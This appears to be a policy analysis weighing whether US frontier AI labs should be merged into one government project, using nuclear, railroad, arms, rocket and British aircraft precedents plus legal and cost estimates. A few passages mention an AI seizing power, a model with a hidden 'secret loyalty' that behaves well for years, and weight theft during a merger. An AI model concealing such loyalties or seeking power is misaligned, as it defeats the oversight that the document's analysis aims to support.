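The laboratory then became known for small warheads. In 1956 it promised the Navy one light enough for Polaris, a missile launched from submarines, and the first submarine armed with Polaris went on patrol in 1960. But having a rival didn't guarantee good work. In the 1960s inspectors found that a faulty safety mechanism would have stopped many of the Polaris warheads from exploding.

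At first the two laboratories mainly competed. Both wanted to design each new warhead, so each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's proposal, and a test explosion could settle many disputes. Since the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories have had to judge aging weapons from computer models, old test data and experiments without a nuclear explosion, and mutual review has become much more important. Specialists from each laboratory examine the other's weapons, and the directors report every year on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable.

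AI developers are closer to the position of the US weapons labs after nuclear testing stopped in 1992. Nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real chance to seize power to see what it does, so developers also have to rely on indirect evidence and on people willing to challenge that evidence.

A Soviet case also supports having separate teams. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb. They set up two groups and showed the stolen material to only one. The idea proved unworkable. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the group that hadn't seen it, thought of a different design, which the Soviets tested successfully in 1953. Had both groups started from the stolen idea, they might have made the same mistake.

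These examples support the case for a merger, because they show that one owner can maintain real rivals. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for both American laboratories, and the University of California managed both. But Livermore exists because people outside the project had enough influence to overcome opposition from the project's own advisers. A merged AI project would need outsiders with similar influence and would have to keep funding a second team through years of embarrassing results.

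Rivalry inside the government also kept up the pressure to build more weapons. In 1957 Lawrence and Teller personally urged President Eisenhower not to stop nuclear testing, arguing that more tests would lead to cleaner bombs. Two competing AI teams could lobby for larger training runs in the same way.

### Eight years of government monopoly

Under the 1946 act, companies could build and operate nuclear plants for the commission but couldn't own reactors. The 1954 act let them own reactors under license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade.

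In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, James Erwin of the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform argues that the commission put weapons ahead of cheap electricity, lied about its tests and made islands near Bikini Atoll uninhabitable. He says its environmental record had discredited nuclear power itself by the 1970s.

The commission treated people near its test sites badly, but much of this happened after companies had gained the right to own reactors, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the monopoly. A better explanation is that the commission both promoted nuclear technology and judged its safety. Partly because of this conflict of interest, Congress split those jobs between two agencies in 1974. A single AI project that approved its own models would have the same conflict.

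Erwin's point about electricity is also weaker than it looks. The British government owned its nuclear industry too, yet Britain opened a nuclear power station in 1956, about a year before the first full-scale civilian plant in the United States. State ownership alone can't explain why the Americans were slower.

On the favorable reading, the monopoly moved control of the bomb from the Army to civilians and paid for research that few companies would have funded. The government supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals from 1946, and an experimental reactor in Idaho generated electricity in December 1951. The Navy's submarine reactors became the model for most commercial ones. Private companies were shut out for at most eight years from a market that barely existed, but a monopoly on frontier AI would shut them out of a market that is already large.

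The monopoly failed at its main purpose of keeping the bomb from others. In December 1945 Groves said that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. A few months later the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany. Vermeer notes that American officials kept assuming sole ownership for years after it had become implausible, and he suspects it would be just as unrealistic for frontier AI. Advanced chips may be easier to control than uranium, because they don't occur in natural deposits.

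### What carries over to AI

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He sees three similarities between AI and nuclear technology: both have civilian and military uses, both take great resources and expertise, and some people think either could end civilization. He thinks nuclear-style controls could suit AI if it is very dangerous, stays expensive and depends on physical things that governments can monitor. Frontier training meets the last two conditions for now, because it needs huge numbers of chips.

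In 1942 there was no private atomic industry, so Groves could build his program without taking over anyone's business. But private companies have led the development of frontier AI, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out, and the weapons laboratories now depend on them for it. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers. A merger would have to take over working companies whose shareholders and staff never agreed to join a government program.

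Groves also supplied only the armed forces, so he could fence off whole towns without interrupting service to consumers. A merged AI project would have to either cut off the labs' customers or keep answering their requests over the internet.

An AI project would differ most from the bomb program in its final product. Nuclear controls have concentrated on fissile material, test explosions and missiles, which inspectors can find and count. Model weights are a file, and the closest precedent Vermeer offers for controlling files is encryption. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades. Determined users got it anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weakened versions approved for export left security holes that lasted for years. Vermeer therefore warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software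 or model weights.

The comparison with encryption is somewhat too pessimistic for a single project. Researchers had published the main ideas behind modern encryption, and companies wanted to sell it around the world. A single project could keep its best weights on an isolated network and never release them. But it would have to protect every copy for as long as the model was dangerous, and Groves's well-resourced agents believed they had protected the bomb program's secrets while Fuchs was still sending reports to Moscow.

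## What mergers of railroads, arms makers and rocket builders show

The bomb program provides little evidence about combining companies that already have customers, shareholders and rivals, but governments have done this in other strategic industries. The United States rented its railroads during the First World War, paid arms makers to combine after the Cold War, and in 2006 let its only two makers of large rockets form one company. Britain used government orders to push its aircraft firms together from 1960.

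### One operator for the wartime railroads

In 1917 the American railroads couldn't handle wartime traffic, and supplies sat waiting for trains. There were 2,905 railroad companies, 185 of them major systems, and the law limited how far they could pool their traffic. President Wilson took control of them all at the end of December. As Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, the government rented the railroads rather than taking ownership, suspended the antitrust and anti-pooling laws, and ran the network as a single system.

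Treasury Secretary William McAdoo headed the new agency, which cut inessential passenger trains and bought equipment that any railroad could use. It ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 steam engines for $380 million, according to History.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*. The congestion eased in 1918, although the railroads carried only a few percent more freight than in 1917. Having one operator probably helped more by getting urgent freight through than by increasing the total amount carried.

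The finances went less well. Congress guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the three years before the takeover. Wages rose, and the agency recognized the eight-hour day for 2 million employees, according to Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S.* McAdoo raised freight rates by about a quarter, but this didn't cover the costs. The government paid the companies just over $1 billion in total, according to Financial History (2024).

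The railroad merger is the only one of the four that a government reversed. The 1918 law required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. The owners got them back on March 1, 1920, after 26 months, with a six-month profit guarantee and a promise of more than $530 million in federal money, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. Settling the accounts took much longer, and the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates the agency's abolition to 1939. Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment "reasonably successful" but controversial, and notes that the government didn't repeat it in World War II.

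The return was possible because each company still existed and owned its tracks. A merged AI project could also return chips to their owners. But researchers who had spent two years learning every lab's methods couldn't forget them, and three companies would have claims on any model they had trained together.

### The Pentagon's push for fewer arms makers

At a dinner in 1993, Pentagon officials told arms executives that the shrinking defense budget could no longer support all their companies. The Pentagon let the companies decide whether and with whom to merge, and agreed to pay part of the cost of closing plants and moving staff.

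The number of *prime contractors*, the companies that sell whole weapon systems directly to the Pentagon, fell from 51 to five, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). In several types of weapon, most of the decline happened within five years of the dinner.

| Type of weapon | US suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
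| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined seven of the mergers. The Pentagon expected them to save a net $3.3 billion between 1993 and 2000. With about two years left, it estimated that they had saved $2.1 billion, or 64 percent of that amount, according to GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998). In return, the Pentagon had paid the companies $856 million toward their merger costs, as Saldarini reported in *Contractor mergers save DoD billions* (1998). The companies cut about 18,000 jobs, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998).

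These savings were real but small and hard to measure. Auditors found that the mergers had cut operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither GAO nor the Pentagon could generally separate the mergers' effect on contract prices from the effects of order sizes and accounting changes. Even the full $3.3 billion comes to about $400 million a year, compared with an annual defense budget of around $270 billion.

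The effect on competition is also less clear than the fall from 51 to five suggests. The Department of Defense notes that studies haven't found a strong link between consolidation and higher program prices. Each year from 2012 to 2021, at least two companies competed for 50 to 58 percent of its contract money. For major weapons and equipment, however, the share was usually 15 to 40 percent, and three suppliers make 90 percent of the department's missiles. The department worries most about shortages, weaker incentives to innovate and dependence on a single source.

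By 2022 the department wanted closer review of mergers and more new suppliers, roughly the opposite of its position in 1993. That February, Lockheed Martin gave up its purchase of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust agency, sued to stop it. But blocking a merger is much easier than recreating a lost competitor. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, points out that a newcomer to submarine building would need a shipyard costing billions of dollars and people who understand the Pentagon's contracting rules.

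### Two rocket makers become one

United Launch Alliance (ULA) is the closest precedent for merging AI labs, because the government accepted a monopoly for national security. In the late 1990s the Air Force paid Boeing and Lockheed Martin to develop two families of rockets, Delta IV and Atlas V. It expected commercial satellite companies to buy enough launches to keep both rocket makers in business. That market collapsed, and both considered leaving. But US policy required *assured access to space*, which meant having a second type of rocket in case the first had to stop flying. The Pentagon therefore planned to pay the two companies nearly $550 million a year to keep their factories and launch sites open.

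In May 2005 the companies proposed a joint venture that would keep both rockets but combine the staff and factories. They promised savings of $100 million to $150 million a year, but FTC staff doubted that the government would receive much of that. Moiseyev (2006), in *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, warned the Pentagon that the venture would create a lasting monopoly. Developing a large rocket took many years and more than $1 billion, he wrote, so even if a firm such as SpaceX tried to enter, it would probably need more than two years to affect the market.

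The Pentagon agreed that the savings wouldn't outweigh the harm to competition, according to FlightGlobal's *DoD gives go-ahead to Boeing/Lockheed joint venture*. It still supported the merger because it expected a single workforce that launched more often to be more reliable. The FTC then approved the venture 5–0. It required fair treatment of other satellite makers and launch companies but did nothing to replace the lost competition between Boeing and Lockheed. ULA began operating in December 2006, 19 months after the announcement.

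Combining the two businesses took years longer. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2008) describes a plan to reduce five sites to two at a cost of $205 million. ULA hoped to move about 30 percent of the Atlas production staff to Alabama, but Pentagon contract managers doubted that even 10 percent would go. At Boeing's site in Huntington Beach, California, 41 percent of the salaried staff agreed to move to Denver. One computer system was likely to cost nearly twice the original estimate. The Air Force deducted $105 million a year in savings from its future budgets before the government gave the merger final approval.

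### Did the merger make launches more reliable?

ULA's launch record is excellent. Its rockets had completed more than 90 missions in a row by 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch at a Crossroads*. ULA didn't lose a mission until November 2026.

But Atlas V and Delta IV were also reliable before the merger. All 21 of their operational launches between 2002 and June 2008 succeeded, and most came before ULA existed. A rocket that works 95 percent of the time would still have a 34 percent chance of 21 straight successes, so the early record doesn't prove that the two companies were already as good as ULA later became. It does mean there is no clear evidence that reliability improved after the merger.

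Closer government supervision is at least as good an explanation. After a run of failures in 1998 and 1999 destroyed three national security satellites, a presidential review recommended more independent checks and more government involvement in each launch. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch* credits this oversight with notable improvements, but it also made launches much more expensive. The government could have supervised two companies in the same way, and had begun to do so.

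### Prices and the Russian engine

The Air Force bought from ULA without competition and focused on successful launches rather than cost. By 2010 defense officials expected costs to rise at an unsustainable rate. The program's estimated cost then nearly doubled, from $35 billion to $69.6 billion, though much of the increase came from adding ten years and 59 rockets. The estimate per rocket rose by about a fifth, from roughly $385 million to $464 million. This is a crude measure, because both totals include much more than the rockets and the second includes more years of inflation. But it gives no sign that the merger made launches cheaper.

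ULA also depended on Russia for the RD-180, the main engine of its Atlas V rocket. American officials had welcomed the use of this engine as a way to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile countries. In 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine, Russia's deputy prime minister threatened to stop supplying engines for military launches. Lockheed had chosen the engine years before the merger, so the merger didn't create this weakness. ULA's other rocket, Delta IV, was supposed to be the backup for such a problem, and having that backup had justified the merger. But by 2016 ULA planned to retire most versions of Delta IV.

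### What SpaceX changed

SpaceX challenged the merger in 2006 and lost. It sued the Air Force in 2014 over a contract that reserved 35 rocket cores for ULA, and in 2015 it won approval to compete for some military launches. Its first launch under the Air Force's main program came in December 2018, 12 years after the merger, so Moiseyev was right that an entrant would take far longer than two years.

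SpaceX gave the government a second supplier at a time when Congress wanted to stop using the Russian engine. Its effect on prices is harder to measure. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Space Force, which now buys military launches, ordered 18 launches from SpaceX for $1.6 billion, or about $89 million each. That is far below ULA's program cost per rocket, but the two figures cover different missions and services. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2016 that the companies' launch prices weren't directly comparable.

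SpaceX has been most valuable as a replacement when ULA's rockets couldn't fly. After ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, had a booster problem in February 2026, the Space Force stopped using it for military payloads (Breaking Defense, *Space Force pauses national security launches on Vulcan*, 2026). In October it moved six launches to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). On November 15 Vulcan failed ten minutes into a flight and lost 40 Amazon satellites. *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (Smith, 2026) calls this the first total failure in ULA's history. If ULA had still been the only supplier, the United States would have had almost no way to launch its large military satellites, because Delta IV has retired and Boeing has reserved the last six Atlas V rockets.

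Even with SpaceX, there is little backup launch capacity. Blue Origin, the third main supplier, hasn't flown its large rocket since one exploded on the launchpad in May, and SpaceX plans to use its Falcon 9 less. *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) cites a forecast, made before the November failure, that the industry would fall about 150 launches short of demand through 2030. The Space Force had already admitted two more startups to its competition in July (Novelly, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*, 2026), but they may not help soon, since established rocket makers have typically missed their first launch dates by two to four years.

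### Britain's aircraft mergers

Britain had more aircraft makers in the 1950s than its orders could support. A 1957 defense review predicted that missiles would replace many military aircraft, which made the problem worse. Ministers made it clear that contracts and development money would go to companies that combined, but they didn't nationalize the firms.

By the end of 1960, two groups built most of Britain's airplanes. Vickers, English Electric and Bristol had formed the British Aircraft Corporation, and Hawker Siddeley had bought de Havilland, Blackburn and Folland. Westland took over the helicopter makers. Handley Page stayed independent, received few government orders and collapsed in 1970.

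Many of the firms' design teams and factories went on working separately for several years after the change of ownership. The TSR-2 bomber shows how hard it was to combine them. The government had made a merger a condition of the contract, so Vickers and English Electric, former rivals at opposite ends of England, each designed half of the plane while their owners were still negotiating. It ran late and far over budget, and the government canceled it in 1965 after only one aircraft had flown. The merger was only partly to blame, because changing military requirements and tangled official supervision also contributed.

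The government nationalized both groups in 1977 and combined them as British Aerospace, then sold its shares in the 1980s. Nobody separated the old firms again. The company's successor, BAE Systems, is one of the world's largest arms makers. British factories make wings for Airbus, but Britain stopped building complete passenger jets in the early 2000s. The mergers may have saved some firms from bankruptcy, but they couldn't give Britain a home market as large as America's, which let American companies spread their development costs over many more planes.

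When a country has only one important supplier of a product, the government may have to rescue it. The engine maker Rolls-Royce bought its main British rival in 1966 and went bankrupt in 1971 over the cost of a new engine. The government had to nationalize it because the armed forces and several airlines depended on its products. A government with a single AI project would find it just as hard to let that project fail.

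### How the four cases compare

| Case | Reason offered | Time taken | Measured result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | Wartime congestion | Days to take over, 26 months in all | Congestion eased, at a cost of just over $1 billion | Back to their owners in 1920 |
| US arms makers | A smaller defense budget | About five years | $2.1 billion saved by late 1998, by the Pentagon's estimate | Still merged, with closer review of new mergers |
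| ULA | Assured access to space | 19 months to form, years to integrate | No lost missions for almost 20 years, no clear fall in cost | Still merged, but without its monopoly |
| British aircraft | Too few orders | About two years, then a second merger in 1977 | No reliable figure for savings | Still merged, and private again since the 1980s |

The arms makers were on course to save much of what the Pentagon expected, and ULA's savings were obscured by program costs that were rising for other reasons, so the cases don't quite show that savings always fall short of promises. But in each case nobody could verify the savings afterward, because there was no unmerged industry to compare. An adviser who expects a merged AI project to save money should therefore ask who will record the labs' separate costs before they combine.

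ULA's rockets were reliable, but the merger may not have been the cause. The railroads give the best evidence that a single operator can solve a problem that separate companies can't. Each company's trains blocked the others', which was a coordination problem. The race among AI labs is also a coordination problem, so the railroads offer some support for merging the labs to address it. Preventing theft of model weights is more like making rockets reliable, where strict supervision may explain most of ULA's success.

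Mergers were hard to reverse except where the government had planned the reversal from the start. In the other three industries, the original companies had disappeared or given up their factories and staff. By the time the Pentagon changed its mind about consolidation, it could only protect the competitors that remained.

A new entrant clearly corrected the problem in only one case, when SpaceX ended ULA's monopoly. No comparable newcomer rescued the British airliner industry, and the Pentagon was still trying to attract new arms makers almost 30 years after the dinner.

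### What a ban on outside training would remove

ULA had a monopoly on large military launches but not on building rockets, so SpaceX could develop its rockets, launch commercial satellites and gain experience for years before the Air Force accepted it. A single AI project needs a ban on training models outside it, and that ban would stop a newcomer from building a model that could prove the project wrong. If the American government had barred other companies from building rockets in 2006, it would not have had Falcon 9 in 2026.

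The loss could be greater in AI than in rocketry because new AI companies can enter much faster. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had carried out the largest training run that Berg and Ho knew of. A design like Belfield's, which lets companies train smaller models and adapt the project's models, would preserve some expertise outside the project. But those companies would still need a legal way to return to the frontier. For example, the ban on training larger models could expire unless Congress renews it.

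New companies can remedy slow failures, such as high prices or an aging design. They would do little against a stolen model or an attempted coup, which could be over before a new company had bought its first chips. Existing rivals matter more than potential ones for those dangers.

### Where AI differs

Three of the four industries had too little work for their companies. Arms budgets were falling, the commercial launch market had collapsed and British aircraft firms lacked orders, so some of these companies would probably have merged or closed anyway. The AI labs are growing and can't get enough chips. A merger would therefore close down successful competitors instead of rescuing weak ones, and the government would have to justify it by its security and safety benefits alone.

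The government was also the main buyer of weapons and large military launches, which gave it some control even over a monopoly. It could demand cost records, delay orders and help a competitor. More than a billion people use AI, and most of the labs' revenue comes from private customers, so a merged project would depend less on Pentagon purchases than ULA did.

Rocket failures are also obvious. Vulcan's customers knew within an hour that their satellites were lost, and ULA could use the flight data to look for the cause. A model with a secret loyalty might work perfectly for years, so a long record of good behavior would be much weaker evidence of reliability than 90 successful launches.

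Finally, none of these governments merged companies to slow them down. Wilson wanted freight to move faster, and the Pentagon wanted satellites in orbit on time. The cases offer evidence about savings, reliability and competition, but they can't show whether the head of a merged AI project would delay a dangerous training run when the government paying for it wanted results.

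## What the transition would cost in law, staff, money and time

The government would have to create a merged project before anyone could ask it to delay a training run. It would need legal authority or the owners' consent, and then money to pay the owners. The project would also have to keep the researchers and combine the labs' code and data centers without losing any weights. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has tested the legal step and given some evidence about the others.

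### What the Defense Production Act allows

Officials who want control of a lab usually turn first to the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in the act's first title. The first lets the president require a company to fill government orders before others, and agencies use it routinely, including for software. The second lets him make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defense requires. Presidents used this second power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but its limits are largely untested.

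The main dispute is whether the president can order a company to supply something it doesn't already make. Some agencies think he can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, thinks the law's text doesn't give him that power, and the standard rules let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a reasonable case for demanding Claude on different contract terms, but a weaker one for demanding a retrained Claude, because that looks like a new product and the demand might also raise free-speech questions.

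A model trained jointly by three labs would also be a new product. The Defense Production Act's allocation power might let a president assign one lab's data centers to another, but the act doesn't clearly let him transfer a company's shares, combine its research staff with a rival's or forbid it to train models. The original act came closer because its second title let the government requisition materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *Defense Production Act*. Congress let that title lapse in June 1953.

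The rest of the act also keeps expiring. When most of it lapsed in autumn 2025, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The latest deadline was September 30, 2026, and a draft funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move it to December 11. A House bill would renew the act for five years but allow first-title orders only in a declared emergency or disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That limit may not restrain the president much, since he declares national emergencies himself.

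### Seizure, agreement and acts of Congress

A president who seized the labs without approval from Congress would face the precedent of the steel seizure case. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures at the time, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. A president today would have less legal authority to rely on, because the act's requisition title has lapsed. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress, and a court could count the lapse against a president who seized a lab.

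The labs could also merge by agreement. Antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and combining the three leading labs would be an obvious case. Federal regulators could decline to sue, as they did with the two rocket makers, but state attorneys general and foreign regulators could still object. The Defense Production Act permanently protects certain voluntary agreements from antitrust suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014). This protection could help labs cooperate on security, but it doesn't generally permit mergers.

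| Step | Existing authority | Need for an act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Put government work first at each lab | Priority orders | None while the Defense Production Act is in force |
| Assign one lab's compute to another | Allocation power, largely untested | Disputed |
| Order a lab to train a new model | Compelled contracts, disputed | Probable |
| Merge by agreement | Ordinary company law, subject to antitrust | None if regulators and courts allow it |
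| Take a lab from unwilling owners | No clear authority since 1953 | Yes, and money to pay for it |
| Ban frontier training outside the project | No clear authority | Yes |

Even a friendly merger would eventually need an act of Congress to impose the ban in the last row. But Congress can't make researchers stay, because the Constitution forbids forced labor.

### How the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has gone

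In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts, which conflicted with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24 he threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Three days later the administration had apparently dropped that threat, according to Lawfare. Instead, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

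Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued the label under two different laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). In August a California judge permanently blocked one version, along with Hegseth's order that defense contractors stop dealing with Anthropic, because they violated the company's constitutional rights. In September a Washington appeals court upheld the other version by 2–1. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The law is still unsettled nine months after the first threat. This fight is only over who may sell software to the Pentagon, and owners who stood to lose a whole company would presumably fight harder.

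In the Washington court's ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). After a forced merger, the government would have the same fear about the project, because the people it distrusted would be training its only frontier model.

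Removing Claude took longer than planned. The Pentagon meant to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of several systems, according to the Korean news site iNews24. In September officials expected to move the last classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026), and the BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using it. Palantir, which runs the main intelligence system involved, says the change didn't hamper operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* ["Palantir says the Pentagon no longer uses Anthropic's models"], 2026), though as a contractor it has every reason to say so. One customer needed about seven months to replace one supplier's finished product, and combining the suppliers would be much harder.

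### What the owners could claim

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and courts usually set this at market value. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so an owner could probably claim compensation for model weights and training code as well as buildings and chips.

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). That figure is probably far too low now, because Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to the Congressional Research Service. At February's ratio of valuation to revenue, the company would have been worth about $1.3 trillion in May, though investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows.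 OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Google DeepMind has no market price because Google owns all of it.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its February 2026 valuation | 380 |
| OpenAI, at its October 2025 valuation | 500 |
| One year of Apollo-scale spending, by Berg and Ho's estimate | 244 |
| Pentagon's request for Defense Production Act programs, fiscal 2027 | 30.4 |
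| Unspent money that the act's fund may carry over each year | 0.75 |

Even at these old prices, the two independent labs would cost $880 billion, about 29 times the Pentagon's whole request for the act's programs. The government couldn't count on lowering the price by threatening to take them, because courts generally ignore price changes caused by the taking itself.

The labs' compute contracts would be a second burden, because the merged project would have to honor them, renegotiate them or pay the suppliers for breaking them. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. Adding this to the purchase price would double-count it, since investors already allow for a company's obligations when they value it. But a project created to go slowly would still have bills that only fast growth could cover, and its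 director would be under pressure to keep releasing better models.

Some designs need much less public money. In a merger by agreement, shareholders could swap their shares for shares in the new company, and the Treasury would pay nothing at first. Renting the labs, as Wilson rented the railroads, would be harder, because he guaranteed the railroads' owners payments based on past profits, and the labs have mostly made losses. The government could also ban the companies from frontier training without taking them over. Courts often don't require payment when a rule bans one use of a property and leaves others, but they consider how much value the owner loses. This ban would remove most of the reason for the labs' high valuations, so years of lawsuits would be likely.

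### Hallard's argument about staff

Buying a lab doesn't guarantee that the people who make it valuable will stay. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* He argues that labs have no reliable recipe for a good model and depend on *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgment that people haven't written down but use, for example, when a training run goes wrong for no obvious reason. Researchers can also leave easily, because California doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor and many of the key people are already rich.

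He then imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals, and the company declining in stages.

1. Staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. The new version takes twice as long as usual.
2. Three or four essential people leave within a month, probably starting with senior safety researchers. Their replacements have to learn fragile systems, which slows other teams.
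3. Investors start to worry about political risk, so the lab struggles to raise money for the chips it has promised to buy.
4. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff.
5. The product falls behind, customers leave, and employees who joined for the money follow those who left on principle.

In a thought experiment whose specifics jhallard calls invented, the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

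Events since February fit the third stage badly. Anthropic spent months in open conflict with the president, yet its revenue more than tripled between February and May, and it filed for a stock market listing on June 1. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after the ban. So a public fight with the government doesn't by itself start the decline. The earlier stages are still untested, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain anything.

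The story also depends on rival labs that can take the staff and customers. In a single project with a ban on outside training, a frontier researcher who quit would have to move abroad, work on smaller models or retire, so fewer people would probably leave than jhallard imagines. But the slowdown in his first stage could still happen, and it would be harder to notice without another Western lab for comparison.

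He raises the best objection himself, which is that a government could wait until labs have automated their own research, as they are trying to do. A lab run by 15 executives and many AI systems would be much easier to control than one that needs 200 irreplaceable people. But the staff's freedom to leave is also a check on whoever runs the project, so waiting would make the transition more dangerous as well as easier, because automation would weaken that check.

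### What happened when labs combined or lost people

The closest real precedent is Google's merger of its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind. Google announced it in April 2023 and released the first version of Gemini, the labs' joint flagship model, almost eight months later, in December. Google wasn't regularly competing for first place until 2025, but it was already behind OpenAI when the merger started, so the merger can't account for the whole delay. Google has been near the top since, which shows that two research groups can combine without permanently falling behind.

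The Google merger was also unusually easy. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, both groups could use its chips, and nobody needed a security clearance or lost their shares. A forced merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have none of these advantages, so the Google case is better evidence for the low end of an estimate than the high end.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how much power a lab's staff can have. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which could offer them the same kind of work and plenty of chips. He was back within five days. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of another lab, Inflection. Inflection's owners kept the company, but it stopped competing at the frontier.

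Meta took the opposite approach in 2025, when it recruited top researchers from its rivals, without their organizations, by offering very large pay packages. In 2026, jhallard wrote that Meta still wasn't back among the leaders, though its Muse Wonder model did well on one test in October. This suggests that excellent researchers may need more than a year to become an effective team, which is longer than the present lead over China.

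### How many months a merger could lose

The delay depends on how long each task takes and how much normal work it displaces. For example, a task that takes five months and displaces a fifth of normal work delays progress by one month. The numbers below are estimates based on judgment, and they add up to the delays of three and nine months used in the earlier calculation of the lead.

| Task | Low case | Months lost | High case | Months lost |
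|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management and research plan | 2 months, 25% of work | 0.5 | 10 months, 20% of work | 2 |
| Code and training methods | 5 months, 20% | 1 | 15 months, 20% | 3 |
| Data centers | 5 months, 10% | 0.5 | 10 months, 15% | 1.5 |
| Clearances | 5 months, 20% | 1 | 10 months, 25% | 2.5 |
| Total | | 3 | | 9 |

In the low case, the labs agree on a director and a research plan beforehand, finish their current training runs, and combine only the next one. In the high case, the project does only a fifth of its normal work for ten months while rival teams argue over whose design to use.

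Combining the labs' code would be a large part of the work because the labs have built their methods around different chips. Google trains on its own chips, while OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia's. As jhallard points out, a lab can put extra chips to use quickly, but improvements designed for one model may not work in another. Getting security clearances for staff could take even longer. A top-secret clearance often takes most of a year, and foreign citizens normally can't get one.

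The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how awkward it could be to exclude people by nationality. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic turned off both models for every customer until the department lifted the order on June 30. A project that suddenly restricted its weights to cleared citizens would have to sort its own researchers by citizenship and clearance, and it couldn't avoid this by locking everyone out.

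The table leaves out the time before integration starts. The two rocket makers took 19 months to form their joint venture, even though both wanted to merge. The labs could keep training models during the legal stage, so they wouldn't lose all of that time, but a merger that Congress began to debate today might not be complete before 2029.

### Why the handover is dangerous

The weights could be easiest to steal while the labs are combining. Staff would be copying files between sites and opening temporary accounts. If engineers connected the labs' networks before securing the weakest one, an intruder there could reach the other two. Some employees would be angry about the merger or about to leave, and security teams would be busy reorganizing. Foreign intelligence services would be able to learn of this disruption from news reports.

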